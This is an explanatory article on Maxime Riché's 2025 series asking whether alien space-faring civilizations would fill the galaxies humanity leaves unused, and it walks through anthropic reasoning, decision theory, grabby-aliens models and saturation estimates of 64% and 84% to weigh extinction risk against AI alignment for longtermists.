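# Maxime Riché on how common space-faring civilizations are and what that means for AI risk

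## The question Riché asks and the ideas it rests on

In February and March 2025, Maxime Riché, an AI safety researcher, published a series of posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk and how to do the most good. Riché asks how much human extinction would matter in the long run if alien civilizations would settle the galaxies that humanity's descendants otherwise would have settled. The answer affects how longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, should divide their effort between keeping humanity alive and improving what a surviving humanity, or the AI systems it builds, would do.

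Longtermists usually start from the size of the reachable universe, the region that a civilization leaving Earth now could ever get to, which holds billions of galaxies. Nearly all the lives that Earth's descendants might live would therefore be far from Earth and far in the future, and extinction this century would prevent them. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, traces this reasoning to Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being, implies that we should make it as likely as possible that humanity eventually settles space.

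That reasoning relies on the assumption that if humanity does not use these galaxies, nobody will, which depends on who else is out there. Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, discussed this using the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the step from 99% to 100% is far worse than the step from peace to 99%, because only total extinction ends human history. Tabarrok answered that if aliens will bring about the valuable future whether or not we destroy ourselves, the last step makes little difference, because extinction would change only who uses the galaxies.

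### The argument in premises

Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, turned this challenge into hypotheses one can try to measure. A space-faring civilization (SFC) here means a civilization, biological or run by AI, that spreads across many galaxies and uses their resources. The argument has the following steps.

1. If humanity's descendants do not take their share of the reachable universe, other space-faring civilizations will take most of it. Riché calls this the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis.
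2. Those civilizations would produce about as much value per unit of resources as humanity's would, in expectation. This is the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis.
3. So the universe loses little value if humanity never becomes space-faring. This is the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis.
4. A civilization from Earth that does spread keeps others out of the region it takes, whether it uses that region well or badly.
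5. So impartial longtermists should worry less about whether Earth produces a space-faring civilization, and more about whether the one it produces is aligned, meaning that it has good values and the ability to act on them.

The first two premises combine by multiplication. Suppose humanity would take 100 units of resources, and in its absence others would take 60 of those units and create 90% as much value with each. Then 54 units' worth of value would survive human extinction, and the loss would be 46 instead of 100. If others took everything but created nothing of value, the loss would be the full 100, so saturation reduces the loss only if similarity holds to some degree. Riché calls the surviving fraction (0.54 in this example) the ENH ratio, and describes the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis as "75% correct" when the ratio is 0.75. These percentages measure how much value is retained,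 not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Riché's best guess that the saturation premise is 84% correct is not a probability either.

Step 5 puzzled several readers of the introduction, who could not see the difference between raising the chance of "alignment and a space-faring civilization" and raising the chance of "alignment, given a space-faring civilization". Riché answered that the first probability equals the second multiplied by the chance that humanity becomes space-faring. If that chance is 50%, and a space-faring humanity would be aligned 40% of the time, the joint probability is 20%. A programme that prevents some nuclear wars might raise the 50% to 60% without changing the 40%, which would raise the joint probability to 24%. On the standard view, those four percentage points are a large gain. If the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis held in full, they would be worth nothing,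 because the civilizations that replaced humanity would on average do equally well.

Riché limits the argument in two ways. First, Riché defines extinction as the end of intelligent life on Earth, and in the series mostly equates this with Earth never producing a space-faring civilization. If an AI killed every human and then spread through space, that would not count as extinction. Second, Riché addresses the conclusion to impartial longtermists, who count a good outcome equally wherever it occurs and whoever brings it about. Riché grants that someone who cares only about their own precise values, and expects humanity to carry them out, has grounds to reject the second premise.

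One commenter, an astrobiologist, objected that too much is unknown about the origin of life and sentience to direct millions of dollars in donations using estimates of alien density. Another replied that distrusting a best guess doesn't justify setting the density to zero, and that someone truly clueless about aliens couldn't call any work on extinction risk good or bad on balance. Riché went further and argued that ignorance strengthens both hypotheses. He reasoned that with no information about how humanity differs from other civilizations, we should treat it as typical, and that when the range of possible densities is wide, the possibilities with many civilizations get much of the weight. The first argument is only as good as the rule that we should presume ourselves typical. The second depends on a choice of decision theory, which the last part of this section discusses.

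### Where the question came from

The question predates Riché's series. Riché's notes quote the essayist Brian Tomasik, who wrote in 2015 that the case for humans colonizing space becomes less obvious if extraterrestrials would colonize our region if we didn't. In the discussion of *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) guessed that aliens would on average occupy between 30% and 95% of space in our absence.

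The best-known exchange began in July 2023, when the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) published *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* on the EA Forum. Ord drew humanity's value as a curve over time and measured the worth of the future by the area under it, which equals average value multiplied by duration. In a comment, the philosopher William MacAskill listed conditions under which raising the average matters more than extending the duration. One was that a civilization of nonhuman origin would use the resources we would use and is similarly good. These are Riché's two premises. In another comment, MacAskill suggested that one could reasonably put 90% on a new technological species evolving on Earth after us, and 90% on aliens settling the solar systems that we would have settled. Preventing extinction would then be about "how interstellar resources are used, not whether they are used at all".

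Riché's notes quote that remark and, directly after it, Ord's statement that we are more likely alone in the affectable, or reachable, universe. In the original thread, Ord was answering a different comment, in which MacAskill estimated that if we will meet expanding aliens in a billion years, each year's delay in setting out loses about a millionth of the accessible resources, compared with one part in five billion lost to the expansion of the universe. Ord replied that the chapter had left aliens out because we are more likely alone and because it is unclear which model of several interacting civilizations is best. Ord still called their presence "quite a plausible possibility", but doubted MacAskill's number. Ord roughly calculated that a year's delay would lose only one part in 300 million if civilizations were a billion light years apart and expanding at close to the speed of light.

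Ord gave another answer to the remark about how resources are used: the curve covers the consequences of what we control, so it includes alien civilizations only as far as we affect them. He therefore did not dispute that extinction would matter less if others were coming. But such a curve falls to zero when humanity ends, whether or not another civilization then fills the galaxies, so it cannot reflect the replacement MacAskill had in mind. MacAskill's 90% was an illustration, and neither philosopher tried to estimate the real share, but Riché set out to do so.

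The page for Riché's series *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (2025) lists nine titles, seven of which were published. The first four were an introduction (21 February 2025), a review of models of how densely civilizations are spread (27 February), a post on how to weigh possible worlds (6 March) and a post of formal definitions (13 March). The next three were the estimate of how much other civilizations would take (17 March), the case for similarity (18 March) and the practical implications (20 March). All three came out during an EA Forum debate week about whether to prioritize survival or the quality of the future. Part 7, on reasons for optimism about studying the question, and part 8, a description of the research project, were still listed only by title in October 2025.

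Riché presented the series as an introduction to a project seeking funding. The numbers in the series are a first pass from early 2025. According to a note to part 9, now titled *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI...*, the work had by then taken about 100 hours on saturation, another 100 on similarity and 200 on writing. As of November 2026, the recent posts on Riché's LessWrong profile are about AI training and rogue AIs, and none continues the series.

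### What we can reach and what we see

Space is expanding, and distant galaxies recede so fast that nothing leaving Earth today could ever reach them. Ord puts the limit at 16.7 billion light years. We can still see galaxies beyond that limit by the light they sent out long ago, and the observable universe extends to about 46 billion light years. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the reachable part is about one twentieth of the observable universe, which is the figure Riché uses.

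We see no space-faring civilization in the part of the universe visible to us. Riché's series needs only this fact, the Fermi observation. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), described the puzzle it creates, the Fermi paradox: with so many stars, even a tiny chance of aliens around each one should give thousands of civilizations nearby, and any that arose millions of years ago has had time to colonize the galaxy. The Fermi observation is still compatible with a universe that later becomes crowded, because it rules out only civilizations that we would be able to see by now. Leaving cosmic expansion aside, a civilization that set out three billion years ago, at half the speed of light, from a galaxy one billion light years away would have arrived here a billion years ago, so we can be sure that it does not exist. If it had set out 500 million years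 ago instead, the light of its departure would not have reached us yet, and we would see no sign of it.

Ord's view that we are probably alone has research behind it. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) replaced single guesses about the origin of life and intelligence with the full range of scientific uncertainty. They found a 30% chance that we are alone in the visible universe and a 53% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way. The reachable universe is larger than the Milky Way but smaller than the visible universe, so the chance that we are alone in it should lie between those figures. The Fermi observation then raises that chance.

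### Reasoning from one's own existence

People disagree about how much our own situation should change such estimates. Suppose astronomy leaves two possible worlds equally likely. In the sparse world, one civilization arises and sees an empty sky. In the crowded world, a hundred arise. Ten of them see an empty sky because they are early or remote, and the other ninety see other civilizations. We see an empty sky, and the question is which of the two worlds we are in.

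Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were a random pick from the actual observers in some chosen class. If the class is all civilizations, a random pick is certain to see an empty sky in the sparse world and has a 10% chance of seeing one in the crowded world, so the odds are ten to one for the sparse world. If the class includes only civilizations that see an empty sky, the evidence favours neither world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we reason as if we were a random pick from all possible observers, which favours worlds that contain more observers in our position. The crowded world has ten of those and the sparse world has one, so the odds are ten to one for the crowded world. Switching from the broad version of SSA to SIA shifts the odds a hundredfold, even though the astronomical evidence is the same.

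### Causes, evidence and exact copies

The remaining ideas concern choice. According to Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the merit of an option depends on what we believe it would cause under causal decision theory (CDT), and on what it is evidence for under evidential decision theory (EDT). The standard example is Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Followers of CDT take both boxes, because their choice can't change the contents and the open box adds $1,000 either way. Followers of EDT take only the closed box, because people who do so get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000.

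The evidence that matters to Riché is about exact copies, which are agents identical to you down to the position of every particle, living in other parts of the world. If the universe is infinite, or large enough, such copies should exist, though they could never contact each other. If you have one copy and each of you is deciding whether to give $10 to charity, you will both make the same choice. Under CDT, deciding to give is worth $10, and under EDT it is worth $20. The series relies on what Riché calls the most conservative form of EDT, which is CDT plus the assumption that we control our exact copies.

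Anthropic decision theory (ADT), proposed by Stuart Armstrong, applies the same idea to the two worlds. An agent keeps the ordinary probabilities, here 50% each, and chooses as if it controlled every decision linked to its own. If the ten civilizations that see an empty sky in the crowded world are all copies of ours, whatever we decide happens ten times there and once in the sparse world. Someone who wants to maximize total value will then bet as a believer in SIA would, but still consider the two worlds equally likely.

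The saturation premise depends on this choice. Our own acts have the largest effects in worlds where we are alone, because our descendants get everything there. A follower of CDT who ignores copies therefore gives those worlds the most weight. Counting copies shifts weight toward saturated worlds, where Riché argues copies are orders of magnitude more numerous than in empty ones. He concedes in a forum comment that under CDT the hypothesis may be "pretty incorrect".

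Rejecting EDT is not quite enough to escape the conclusion, however. A follower of CDT who accepts SIA gives the crowded world odds of ten to one, and so gives it the same extra weight without counting the acts of copies towards the value of any decision. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines a similar overlap in Newcomb's problem. If you might be a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the box, CDT too may favour taking only the closed box, since your choice could cause the predictor to fill it.

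## How the models estimate the number of civilizations

To estimate how much of our share other civilizations would take, Riché needed to know how many to expect. The estimates come from models of how hard it is for civilizations to arise, and many of these models also take the Fermi observation into account. Riché reviews the models and sorts them by how civilizations appear and whether they spread.

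A civilization appears only after its planet has passed a series of steps, such as the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence. Some models treat these as try-once steps, which a planet either passes or fails for good. Others treat them as time-dependent steps, which have repeated chances to occur, so planets that stay habitable longer are more likely to pass them. In some models, each civilization stays where it arose, while in others, civilizations expand as fast as they can and prevent new ones from arising wherever they go. Combining these two choices gives four families of models.

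| | Civilizations stay put | Civilizations spread and block others |
|---|---|---|
| **Try-once steps** | Drake equation | Drake equation with expansion |
| **Time-dependent steps** | Bayesian analysis of occurrence times | Grabby aliens model |

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by factors such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins and the time that civilizations last. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and Lacki's *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) use models of this kind. Lacki's paper allows for far smaller probabilities than most authors consider and still gives an 18% chance of a crowded universe.

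In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden kept the try-once steps but let civilizations spread between galaxies. S. Jay Olson did the same in a 2020 paper, where he considered how we should update if a survey of the whole sky found no civilizations. Under SIA, that result lowered his estimate of their density by only about a factor of ten. Riché reads the paper's graphs as showing that about half of the universe is already occupied today.

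Analyses of occurrence times start from the dates of major transitions on Earth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered between two and four transitions, including the origin of life and of complex cells, in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). They allowed for the fact that we could only find ourselves on a planet where all the transitions happened in time. According to Riché's summary, they found about a 3% probability that Earth had more than a 1% chance of producing intelligent life. David Kipping used similar evidence in 2020 to study the origin of life, and found that a fast origin was three times as likely as a slow one. These results are compatible because life could start easily but rarely become intelligent.

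### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) built the grabby aliens model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* to explain why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. A grabby civilization expands at a constant speed, visibly changes the region it takes, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. Civilizations that see an empty sky, as we do, can arise only outside these regions.

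The model starts from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Suppose a planet must pass several hard steps in sequence, each of which would usually take much longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of passing all n steps then rises as the nth power of the available time, so doubling the time doubles the chance if there is one step and multiplies it by 64 if there are six. Biologists use the same formula for cancer, in which a single cell must typically collect six or seven unlikely mutations.

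This power law makes humanity look unusually early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. If there are six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce a civilization as one that stays habitable for five billion. Hanson and colleagues calculated that more than 99% of civilizations would therefore appear long after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

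They explain our apparent earliness by proposing that expanding civilizations set a deadline for others to arise. Suppose 1,000 civilizations would arise if none expanded, ten of them by now and 990 much later. We would be among the earliest 1%. But if grabby civilizations fill space soon after our time, most of the 990 never arise, and our date is no longer unusual among those that do.

The model has three parameters, which the authors fitted to separate pieces of evidence:

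- **The number of hard steps.** When life does pass all the steps in time, each hard step takes on average an equal share of the habitable period, however difficult it is, and so does the time left over at the end. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. The 1.1 billion years that remain suggest about four steps, and the 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest about 12. The authors use six as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.
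- **The timescale on which civilizations appear.** The authors assume that humanity's date is a typical birth date for a grabby civilization, so that we are equally likely to hold any place in the order of births. The date counts as evidence even if we never expand.
- **The speed of expansion.** If civilizations expanded slowly, we would probably see some of their regions in the sky. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from a civilization that starts a billion light years away reaches us after a billion years. At 30% of light speed, the civilization itself arrives 2.3 billion years after its light does, which leaves a long time in which to see it coming. At 90% of light speed, this period is only 110 million years. Since we see no such regions, the authors conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

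With these settings, grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. The "quiet aliens" of the title are civilizations that never expand. We should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilizations become grabby.

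The figures in Hanson and colleagues' paper imply a range for the density of civilizations, although Riché writes that the paper gave no numerical estimates of it. They count about 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light years). The observable universe has a volume of about 12,000 cubic gigaparsecs, so it contains about 860 billion galaxies. If each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, the observable universe will have between about 29,000 and 8.6 million civilizations, and the reachable universe roughly 1,400 to 430,000. Riché is right in the narrower sense that the paper gives no full distribution to compare with those from other models. Its model assumes that grabby civilizations exist, so it assigns no probability to our being alone.

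### Three estimates in one unit

Riché compared three works that offer a full distribution. To do this, Riché converted each to the number of civilizations per observable universe once all have appeared, assuming that none die out. Riché distinguishes potential density, which includes civilizations that earlier ones would have blocked, from actual density, which excludes them.

The reachable universe is a twentieth of the size of the observable universe, so twenty civilizations per observable universe means an average of one per reachable universe. Riché takes this as the point where civilizations begin to overlap. Using Finnveden's graphs, Riché estimated that the observable universe contains about 4×10¹⁹ Earth-like planets, so overlap begins at about one civilization per 2×10¹⁸ such planets. This threshold is only a rough guide, because if civilizations arise at random, 37% of regions the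 size of the reachable universe would contain none at that density. The threshold also assumes travel at the speed of light. At half that speed, a civilization can reach only an eighth of the volume, so overlap would begin at about 160 civilizations per observable universe.

Riché thinks the estimate from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* may put the density of civilizations too high. Its strongest adjustment for the Fermi observation rules out only civilizations that arose in the Milky Way and settled it, not those that could have come from other galaxies. However, the estimate also leaves out civilizations that will arise later.

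The conversion raises this estimate further. Riché multiplied the number of civilizations in the Milky Way by two trillion, the estimated number of galaxies in the observable universe. But most galaxies are much smaller than ours, and Hanson and colleagues treat the Milky Way as equivalent to about a thousand average galaxies for events that happen per star. By that figure, the converted density is about a thousand times too high. The error is only about 20-fold if the Milky Way has 10¹¹ stars and the observable universe has 10²², the number Riché uses elsewhere. Such errors matter less than they would for a single number, because the distribution spans many orders of magnitude.

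Finnveden's estimate is the most pessimistic of the three. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord took life arising once per planet as their median, while Finnveden's post uses once per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Finnveden chose a starting point that strongly favoured rare life in order to show that anthropic reasoning favours common life.

Finnveden then estimated that about 1.74×10¹⁶ planets could have sent a civilization to our galaxy by now, if it travelled at 80% of the speed of light. If one planet in 10¹⁵ produced such a civilization, we would expect about 17 arrivals, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 36 million. If only one planet in 10²⁰ did, we would almost certainly see none. Overlap is therefore compatible with what we see only in a narrow range, from about one civilization per 2×10¹⁸ planets to about one per 10¹⁶.

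Finnveden's starting distribution puts only about 0.2% of its probability on each factor of ten in that region, so the probability of overlap is below 0.5%. SIA is an anthropic theory that gives more weight to worlds with more civilizations like ours. Applying it moves nearly all the probability into that region and raises the probability of overlap to about 99%. The median becomes one civilization per 2.6×10¹⁶ planets, or about 1,600 per observable universe and 80 per reachable universe.

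Riché's best guess comes from Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022). Cook's extended model combines hard steps with try-once steps and with delay steps, which take a long time but are almost sure to succeed. It also has settings for how long planets stay habitable, how hospitable the early universe was, what fraction of civilizations expand, and how fast they expand. Cook ran it with bullish, balanced and bearish assumptions about the number of hard steps, and Riché uses the balanced version.

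Before considering any evidence, the balanced version gives roughly even odds that fewer than one civilization at our level arises per observable universe. Cook then took into account our date, the age and remaining lifetime of our planet, and the absence of visible grabby civilizations. Under SSA, with civilizations that have not yet expanded as the reference class, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe became 85% with the balanced assumptions, 64% with the bullish ones and 92% with the bearish ones. Under SIA, it was below 0.1% in all three cases.

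Riché prefers this estimate because it includes time-dependent steps and uses broad assumptions. But Cook chose the balanced assumptions so that the implied number of civilizations would resemble the one in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. Any agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The comparison is approximate. Without the underlying data for the three distributions, Riché recovered them from pixel positions in the published graphs, cleaned them by hand, and extended them with straight lines where they stopped short. The resulting curves are accurate enough to distinguish ten civilizations from ten thousand, but small differences between them mean little.

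### Disputes over the assumptions

Cook's results also challenge the grabby model. Hanson and colleagues argued that our early date is evidence for a deadline, and so for grabby civilizations. Cook applied the form of SSA that they implicitly use and reached the opposite conclusion, that we are probably alone. The reason for our early date could also be that planets around long-lived stars cannot support advanced life. Most of the later civilizations would then never have arisen anyway, so no deadline is needed.

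Cook traces the disagreement to a change of reference class. Hanson and colleagues get their large number of hard steps by comparing us with observers on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth, and in that class we are not especially early. They get the puzzle of our earliness by comparing us with all civilizations, including those on much longer-lived planets. In that larger class, though, our appearance on a short-lived planet is evidence for few hard steps. Cook argues that no single reference class gives both the many hard steps and the long-lived planets that the puzzle requires.

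The 2021 paper contains a partial answer. It addresses the objection that small, long-lived stars make poor homes for life because of stellar flares and because their planets tend to keep one side always facing the star. According to the paper, these problems rule out advanced life only if it must follow a path close to Earth's, and many planets seem to be ocean worlds, where most of the problems matter little. This doesn't answer Cook's point about reference classes, but how long planets stay habitable affects the result. When Cook assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, and gave equal weight to each order of magnitude of most other settings, the probability that we are alone fell to 59%.

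Other critics question whether there were any hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues accept that Earth's history looks as the model predicts. The five most popular candidates (the origins of life, of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, of complex cells, of animals and of humans) each seem to have happened only once, and are spaced about 0.84 billion years apart. But Mills and colleagues propose that Earth's surface was at first unfit for several of these steps, and that each became possible when the environment changed and may then have been quite likely. Carter had set this kind of explanation aside because it was hard to see what would have delayed us. A slowly changing environment would explain the delay. Mills and colleagues present their proposal as a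 testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

If Mills and colleagues are right, a planet that lasts ten times as long does not have a million times the chance of producing a civilization, and much of the puzzle behind the grabby model disappears. They also think that beings like us are more probable than the hard-steps model implies, and the estimates of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rise strongly if intelligence had to wait for something like an oxygen-rich atmosphere. If civilizations are more common, it is harder to explain why we see no others.

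A few expanding civilizations could fill the universe even if a model doesn't assume hard steps. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) leaves them out and uses three parameters: how often expansion starts, how fast it spreads, and the earliest date at which it can begin. Anything that spreads and leaves a region unable to produce observers counts as expansion, including self-copying machines. If expansion can begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spreads at close to the speed of light, it needs to have started in about one galaxy in a billion to fill half of the universe by today. With Kipping's count of galaxies, that is about 120 starts per observable universe, only six times the density at which Riché's civilizations begin to overlap. At a tenth of the speed of light, expansion needs to have started in about one galaxy in a million.

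Speed affects the final result less than these figures suggest. If travel is faster, civilizations from more planets could have reached us by now, so seeing none implies that there are fewer of them. But each civilization can also reach more of the universe, and Finnveden found that these two effects cancel if probes can keep regaining their speed along the way.

The grabby model's estimate of expansion speed assumes that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of conspicuous civilizations does not rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues had already written that if we could be overlooking alien regions, observations of the sky give no information about speed. They suggested that astronomers might search for the faint circular borders of such regions. Cook ran every calculation twice, once assuming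 that no grabby civilization is in view and once assuming only that we are not inside one.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that a mostly full universe with an empty patch around us is in tension with the cosmological principle, which holds that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. This is a weak objection to the grabby model, because that model gives every region the same chance of producing a civilization. Observers like us can arise only in regions that are still empty, so they would see an empty patch wherever they were.

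A more basic assumption is that expansion between galaxies is possible and permanent. A few expanding civilizations would be enough to fill the universe, but if some barrier stops every civilization, the density of space-faring civilizations is zero. The 2024 paper calls a universal ceiling on technology a "strong, contrived and unfounded assumption". Finnveden and Cook excluded most such possibilities by assuming that a minimum share of civilizations expands, at least one in 10,000 for Finnveden and one in 100 for Cook. Finnveden reasoned that if nobody can settle other galaxies, then neither can we, and whether someone else would fill them has no bearing on what we should do.

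## How much of humanity's share others would take

The density of civilizations affects Riché's argument through the saturation figure, which is the share of humanity's potential resources that other civilizations would take if humanity never expanded. In the earlier example, others would take 60 of the 100 units that humanity would have taken, so the figure is 60%. Riché measures resources by volume because matter is spread almost evenly through space on the largest scales.

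### A model in which everyone starts at once

Riché illustrates the link between density and saturation with a simple model. In the model, civilizations arise independently at random places, with an average of D per reachable universe, and all start expanding at the same moment at the speed of light. A civilization can reach a given galaxy only if it starts inside a sphere around that galaxy with the volume of one reachable universe. This sphere contains D civilizations on average, so the chance that it contains none is e^(−D). Civilizations therefore reach a share 1 − e^(−D) of all galaxies.

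If one more civilization appears, it will be the only one able to reach a share e^(−D) of the galaxies within its range. This marginal share falls from 99% at D = 0.01 to 37% at D = 1 and 5% at D = 3, so the universe goes from almost empty to nearly full with only a 300-fold increase in density.

| D | Galaxies that at least one civilization reaches | Newcomer's range that nobody else reaches | Saturation figure for the newcomer |
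|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

Riché treats e^(−D) as the share of humanity's own resources that would go unused without it, which makes the saturation figure 63% at D = 1. But a newcomer does not get every galaxy in its range, because others reach some of them first. At D = 1, it would be first to 63% of them, including the 37% that would otherwise stay empty. So 37/63, or 58%, of what it takes would go unused without it, and the saturation figure falls to 42%. The general formula for the unused share is D/(e^D − 1). This correction does not affect Riché's main results, which come from other people's simulations.

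The model also leaves out timing. Riché points out that a late civilization could matter even in an almost full universe. Suppose earlier civilizations will fill 95% of a region and can never reach the rest. The last civilization to set out can take only the remaining 5%, which would otherwise have gone unused, so its saturation figure is zero even though the region is 95% full. For this reason, Riché looks only at the galaxies that humanity would take.

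### Why the weighting of worlds decides the result

Since nobody knows D, the saturation figure has to be an average over possible worlds. Riché follows Cook in weighting each world by its probability and by the amount of resources our decisions influence there. The saturation figure is then one minus the ratio of the expected resources that would go unused without us to the expected resources we would take.

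A hypothetical example, not from Riché's series, shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose that, ignoring the Fermi observation, D = 0.01 and D = 10 are equally likely. In the sparse world (D = 0.01), a civilization takes 99.5% of its reachable universe, nearly all of which would otherwise stay empty. In the crowded world (D = 10), it takes 10%, almost all of which others would take if it did not exist.

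- **Counting one civilization, as under CDT.** The two worlds together put 99.5 + 10 = 109.5 units of resources at stake. About 99 of these would go unused without us, so the saturation figure is about 10%.
- **Counting all exact copies.** The crowded world has a thousand times as many civilizations, and so a thousand times as many copies of us. For each copy in the sparse world, about 10,100 units are now at stake across both worlds. Only about 104 of these would go unused, so the saturation figure is about 99%.

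Ignoring the Fermi observation makes little difference here. At D = 10, there is about a 92% chance that no aliens would have reached us yet, based on Finnveden's count of the planets from which they could have done so. At D = 1,000, the chance is about one in 6,000. Under the copy-counting rule, a world's weight therefore rises with density until civilizations fill space, and falls sharply at densities where aliens should already have reached us.

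### Where 64% and 84% come from

Finnveden simulated the spread of civilizations from the Big Bang until about 60 billion years later, using about 100,000 random points to represent the galaxies. Each point had some chance of producing a civilization, which then spread at 80% of the speed of light. For each point, Finnveden compared when other civilizations first reached it with when probes from Earth would get there.

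After weighting by copies, Finnveden found that others would already hold 95% of the reachable universe when our probes arrived, and we would take the remaining 5%. Without us, others would eventually reach 64% of that 5%, and the other 36%, about 1.8% of the whole reachable universe, would stay empty. Riché takes his conservative figure of 64% from this result.

The summary of Finnveden's post gives "around 70%" and 30% instead of 64% and 36%. Finnveden does not explain the difference, which is probably due to loose rounding. The 64% figure is the better one to use because it comes from the main simulation and Finnveden also uses it in later calculations of the value of preventing extinction.

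The difference is small compared with the effect of changing the assumptions. If probes cannot regain speed on the way, the saturation figure falls to 51%. It is 49% if planets form early and civilizations develop quickly, and 81% if planets form late and civilizations develop slowly. Finnveden notes that copy-weighting gives the late case about 7.5 times the weight of the main case, and the main case about six times the weight of the early one. If the three cases were equally likely on the scientific evidence alone, the weighted average would be about 78%.

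Riché's best guess of 84% comes from Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk. A graph in the report shows the weighted distribution, across possible worlds, of the share of humanity's resources that would go unused without us. Riché estimated the average by eye at 18%, then measured areas on the graph in pixels and got 16%, which leaves 84%.

Riché also read a figure of 90% from Cook's graphs for a rule that counts copies but ignores the resources each one's descendants would get. This figure is higher because counting resources moves weight towards less crowded worlds, where each copy has more to gain or lose. For example, one of Cook's sample worlds that best fit our observations has about 7,000 expanding civilizations per observable universe, and ours would get about 0.1% of the region it could affect. A typical sample world on which a total utilitarian should bet has only about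 150, and ours would get 31%.

| What our decisions influence | Finnveden's distribution | Cook's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Our own civilization's resources | at most about 1% | at most about 50% |
| The resources of all exact copies | 64% | 84% |

Riché inferred the figures in the first row, rather than calculating them, from the probability that D is above 3 before any weighting for copies. They are approximate ceilings, because worlds with slightly fewer civilizations are partly saturated too. A follower of CDT might get a lower ceiling from Cook's work. Using one form of SSA, Cook found an 85% probability that we are alone in the observable universe, so the saturation figure under that form could be at most 15%.

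Finnveden's starting assumption that life is extremely rare explains the 1% but has little effect on the 64%. Once copies count, the result depends much more on the Fermi observation and the weighting than on the starting distribution, and Finnveden found that a far more optimistic starting distribution hardly changed it. Calling the 64% "conservative" is therefore misleading. The gap between 64% and 84% must come mainly from other differences between the two models, such as when civilizations appear.

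### Whether exact copies exist, and whether they count

The high figures require either that we control our copies or, under CDT, that we accept SIA. Riché acknowledges that a finite universe would contain exact copies only if it were large enough and its initial conditions came in discrete steps, since a continuous quantity could always differ slightly.

The case for copies requires the universe to be infinite or almost inconceivably large, which nobody has observed. Cook cites an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that the nearest identical copy of you is about 10^(10^29) metres away, whereas the observable universe is less than 10^27 metres across. Riché cites a 2011 estimate that the whole universe is at least 250 times the size of the part around us, but 250 times is far too small.

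If the universe is infinite, however, it is unclear how to count the copies. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* points out that rival hypotheses may each imply infinitely many experiences exactly like yours, and asks whether there is a principled way to compare them. The sparse world and the crowded world would both contain infinitely many copies of us. Finnveden and Cook avoid this problem by counting within a very large finite region and assuming that the same ratios hold beyond it. This is a natural approach, but Finnveden offers it as a stopgap until philosophers find a better justification.

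Riché thinks our choices are also correlated with those of approximate copies, whose civilizations arose at other times, and with those of the people who shape other civilizations' futures. On Earth, such people might be the ten or ten thousand with the most influence over AI. Such agents are probably far more numerous than exact copies, and many do not see an empty sky, so including them would give crowded worlds still more weight. Riché expects this to raise the saturation figure above 84% but did not calculate the new figure. Correlation with these agents is also harder to establish than with exact copies, because two people with similar backgrounds often decide differently.

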